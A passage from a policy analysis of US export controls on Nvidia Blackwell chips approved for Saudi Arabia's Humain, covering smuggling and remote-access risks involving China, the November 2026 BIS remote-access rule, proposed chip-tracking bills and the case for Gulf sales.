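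Humain may not need its own licences for all of these chips. Amin told Martin that when Humain builds data centres for the largest cloud companies, those companies buy the chips. They could apply for their own licences, as Microsoft and Oracle did in the UAE, where BIS approved their chips before it approved any for G42. If the unnamed American customer in the October deal gets its own licence, Humain's share would fall from about 27,000 chips to about 12,000.

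The US government would still have to approve the chips, whoever buys them. Reaching 1.9 gigawatts would take between 16 and 22 more approvals the size of the first, or a few much larger ones. The Middle East Institute describes the November decision as a precedent that sets up the legal mechanism for a much bigger build-up. But the decision has so far publicly committed the US to only a small part of what Humain wants, and officials can change the conditions each time they grant a new licence.

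## Could the chips or their computing power reach China?

Someone could ship Humain's chips to China, or Humain could rent their computing power to a Chinese company while the chips stay in Riyadh. Amin's promise about Huawei doesn't prevent either, because it covers only what Humain buys. US export controls on shipping chips have covered Saudi Arabia since 2023. They have covered large-scale renting only since 19 November 2026, although Humain's licence may have ruled out Chinese customers before that.

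### What eight senators feared

On 19 May 2025, a week after Humain was launched, eight Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, urged the secretaries of commerce and state in a letter to reconsider the chip deals Trump had announced in the Gulf. They warned that China's military could gain access to data centres in Saudi Arabia and the UAE and train AI models there for use against American troops abroad or the US itself (Senate Democrats, 2025). They also wanted safeguards to stop the two countries from passing the technology on to China or Russia.

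The senators' evidence was a single sentence in which they wrote that both countries had partnered with Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built relationships with Chinese military universities. They gave no source for these claims, though they footnoted their claims about chip shortages, investment totals and Trump's finances. The Huawei claim is true of Saudi Arabia, which signed a memorandum with the company in 2022. The senators gave no details that would let a reader check the other two claims for either country.

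The letter's numbers fit the UAE better than Saudi Arabia. The senators objected to the sale of "millions" of chips. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) puts the UAE's quota at 500,000 top-tier Nvidia chips a year, while Humain's first order was for 18,000. The senators never mentioned Humain, and much of their letter was about other things, such as American startups waiting longer for chips and Gulf funds buying the Trump family's cryptocurrencies.

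Republicans have also complained about diversion, but their best-known complaints are not about Humain. Senator Jim Banks wrote about smuggling through Southeast Asia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for chip controls in the annual defence bill, as Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*. Sam Winter-Levy, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Hancock he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, probably with more attention to compliance and checks on how buyers use the chips.

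### Shipping the chips to China

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed concerns about smuggling in May 2025, telling reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said a Grace Blackwell system, the kind that holds GB300s, weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack, and that buyers want to keep buying from Nvidia, "and so they monitor themselves very carefully".

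Banks and Warren quoted those remarks in a letter to the commerce secretary, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. That week in March 2026, prosecutors had charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its co-founders, with conspiring to export about $510 million of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors said the group used shell companies and overseas fronts to hide the real buyers. According to the senators, the chips included B200s, which are from the same Blackwell generation as Humain's chips and could not legally be bought by anyone in China.

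The charges weaken Huang's case, though they are allegations and concern servers, not the two-ton cabinets he described. The cabinets' weight would stop someone from carrying the chips out by hand, but a cabinet arrives in Riyadh as freight and could leave the same way if someone falsified the paperwork. The senators also cited a Financial Times estimate that at least $1 billion of advanced AI chips reached China in the three months after the US tightened its controls in 2025.

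They also rejected self-policing, arguing that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome". They meant Nvidia's executives, but Amin has a stake too. For buyers in Southeast Asia, they wanted in-person checks by independent inspectors and commitments that outsiders could audit, with automatic loss of the licence for a verified breach. Humain's licence may contain similar requirements, but its terms aren't public.

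Humain is still unlikely to smuggle chips because, unlike a shell company that can disappear after a delivery, it has fixed sites, a state owner and a continuing need for American licences. Those constraints might not deter a dishonest employee or contractor, so someone still has to check the sites.

Such checks are fairly simple. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said officials need only "send someone to a datacenter and count the server racks". Patel and colleagues agree that inspections are essential, but they think the fear of diversion from the UAE is overplayed, mainly because American cloud companies, or firms working closely with them, will run most of the chips there. This is less clearly true of Humain, whose October 2026 deal with Nvidia gives an American customer about 60% of the capacity, going by The National's figures. Under the UAE's quota, American companies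 were to get 80% of the chips.

Humain also can't lawfully sell its chips to a Chinese company's branch in Riyadh without a licence. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The clarification was needed because some in the industry thought the requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

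Neither the senators' letters nor the press coverage of the smuggling prosecutions cited in this section mentions a case of diversion through Humain. The routes named in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) run through Malaysia and Thailand. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that Humain's chips have not been diverted, because Humain received its first Blackwell chips in December 2025 and investigations of this kind can take years to become public.

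### Renting the chips from Riyadh

A Chinese company can rent computing power instead of smuggling chips. It sends its data and code to the data centre over the internet, trains a model on the chips there and downloads the result. An inspector could not detect this by counting the chips, because none would be missing.

For years US export controls did not restrict supplying computing power through the cloud. BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover this, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies built businesses on supplying this access. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect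 access to American AI* (2026). Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of sending Nvidia chips into China. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead the company.

Humain's reported assurance that Chinese companies would not use its data centres would rule this out, but it is unclear, for example, whether Humain would turn away a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm, or an American cloud company that rents Humain's chips and has Chinese customers. Humain also has not said whether MiniMax used Humain's chips to train humain-m3.

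Even if Humain means to keep its promise, it has to know who its customers are. Patel and colleagues recommend strict identity checks on anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, but warn that such checks can fail. They give the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which had far more experience with export controls than Humain does. They say TSMC made most of the silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips because Huawei ordered it under the name of another company, Sophgo.

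### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, but BIS is still collecting comments and may revise it. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

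Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, BIS's score for chips. That limit equals roughly 750 H100s. A GB300 scores several times higher than an H100, so a few hundred GB300s, about 1% of the chips the US approved for Humain, would exceed it. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several networked into one system.

For Humain, the rule works as follows:

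- **New chips.** Humain's suppliers already needed a licence to ship to Saudi Arabia. They now also need one if they know that Humain will serve Chinese companies above the limit.
- **Chips already in Riyadh.** If Humain starts serving such customers later, Humain or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **Existing customers.** A data centre that was already serving them above the limit has 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or it may face restrictions on future exports.
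- **Customer checks.** Data centres must look into who owns their customers, including indirect owners.

The rule therefore restricts remote access much more than the Huawei promise does, and it applies to Humain regardless of what Amin told American officials. But BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and Chinese companies can still rent computing power below the limit without a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could perhaps keep each site under the limit by leaving its sites unlinked.

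BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS judged that these don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could presumably use this exemption to run TikTok's recommendations on Saudi chips. But the same chips can train a language model, so Humain would need some way to tell what its customer was running.

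The rule made less difference to shipments into Saudi Arabia. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and restored licence requirements that BIS had been enforcing for Saudi Arabia anyway. It also added five countries with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Saudi Arabia gets no advantage from being left off that list. American companies that meet reporting requirements can ship to their own operations in the five countries without a licence, but the rule gives them no such exemption for Saudi Arabia.

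BIS also warned that it could restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or downgrade those countries' status under US export controls. Saudi Arabia wants easier access to chips, like the UAE received in July 2026, so the Saudi government has its own reason to monitor Humain's customers.

### What Congress could add

Before BIS acted, Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the House has passed it. Enacting it would make the controls more durable, because a later administration could withdraw BIS's rule much more easily than it could get a statute repealed.

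Huang's departure also gave lawmakers a chance to push three other bills, which supporters wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. Hancock names them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. According to ABC News, the Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Only the tracking proposal would directly affect chips in Saudi Arabia.

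Tracking would help officials detect smuggling, because they could learn that a chip had left Riyadh without waiting for the next inspection. Nvidia has suggested software that reports each chip's location, but Patel and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to the chip could easily fake the report. A check that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server nearby would be harder to fake, since a signal from China would take longer to arrive. Neither method shows who is using the chip, so officials would also need records of Humain's customers, and perhaps of what those customers run.

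### The case for selling to the Gulf

The Trump administration wants other countries to build their AI on American technology. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the US was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". On this view, export controls should stop misuse without stopping sales.

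Patel and colleagues made the strategic argument in more detail in May 2025. Huawei could not yet make enough Ascend chips to sell them outside China, they argued, so if the US sold to the Gulf straight away, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would build around American hardware before Huawei had anything to offer, and would find it costly to switch later. Gulf money and cheap energy would also help American AI companies, which were running short of electricity for their data centres at home.

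Huawei's shortage also weakens the argument for generous terms. If Humain could not get large numbers of chips from anyone else, the US could afford to insist on strict conditions, including public ones. Humain's behaviour since then suggests it would have accepted a good deal. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, says in Hancock (2026), *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, that Humain wants to stay in the American AI ecosystem and is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's. (Its largest new shareholder so far is Aramco, which is hardly an outsider.)

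Selling chips has kept Humain on American hardware so far, but not on American models, as humain-m3 shows.

### The US approved chips for China too

While the US government was asking Humain for assurances, it was approving chips for Chinese companies directly. It cleared 879,000 from December 2025 to May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is 25 times the number it approved for Humain. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

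The chips approved for China were older than Humain's and included Nvidia's H200, from the generation before Blackwell, and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. But even if one GB300 is as powerful as four H200s, the approvals for China come to about six times the computing power of Humain's whole allowance.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July 2026 that there had been "very few" shipments, though Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them. The Commerce Department cites a January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in defense of its approach. Under that rule, BIS reviews a sale case by case, instead of presuming denial, only if the applicant meets extra security requirements.

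The approvals make it harder to argue that the US must keep every advanced chip away from Chinese companies, since it was willing to let them buy hundreds of thousands. But it still matters who Humain's customers are, because Blackwell chips remained off limits to buyers in China, which gave companies there a reason to seek access through data centres abroad. If Chinese companies do get H200s in large numbers, they will have less need to rent ordinary computing power from Humain, but they will still want to use its newest chips.
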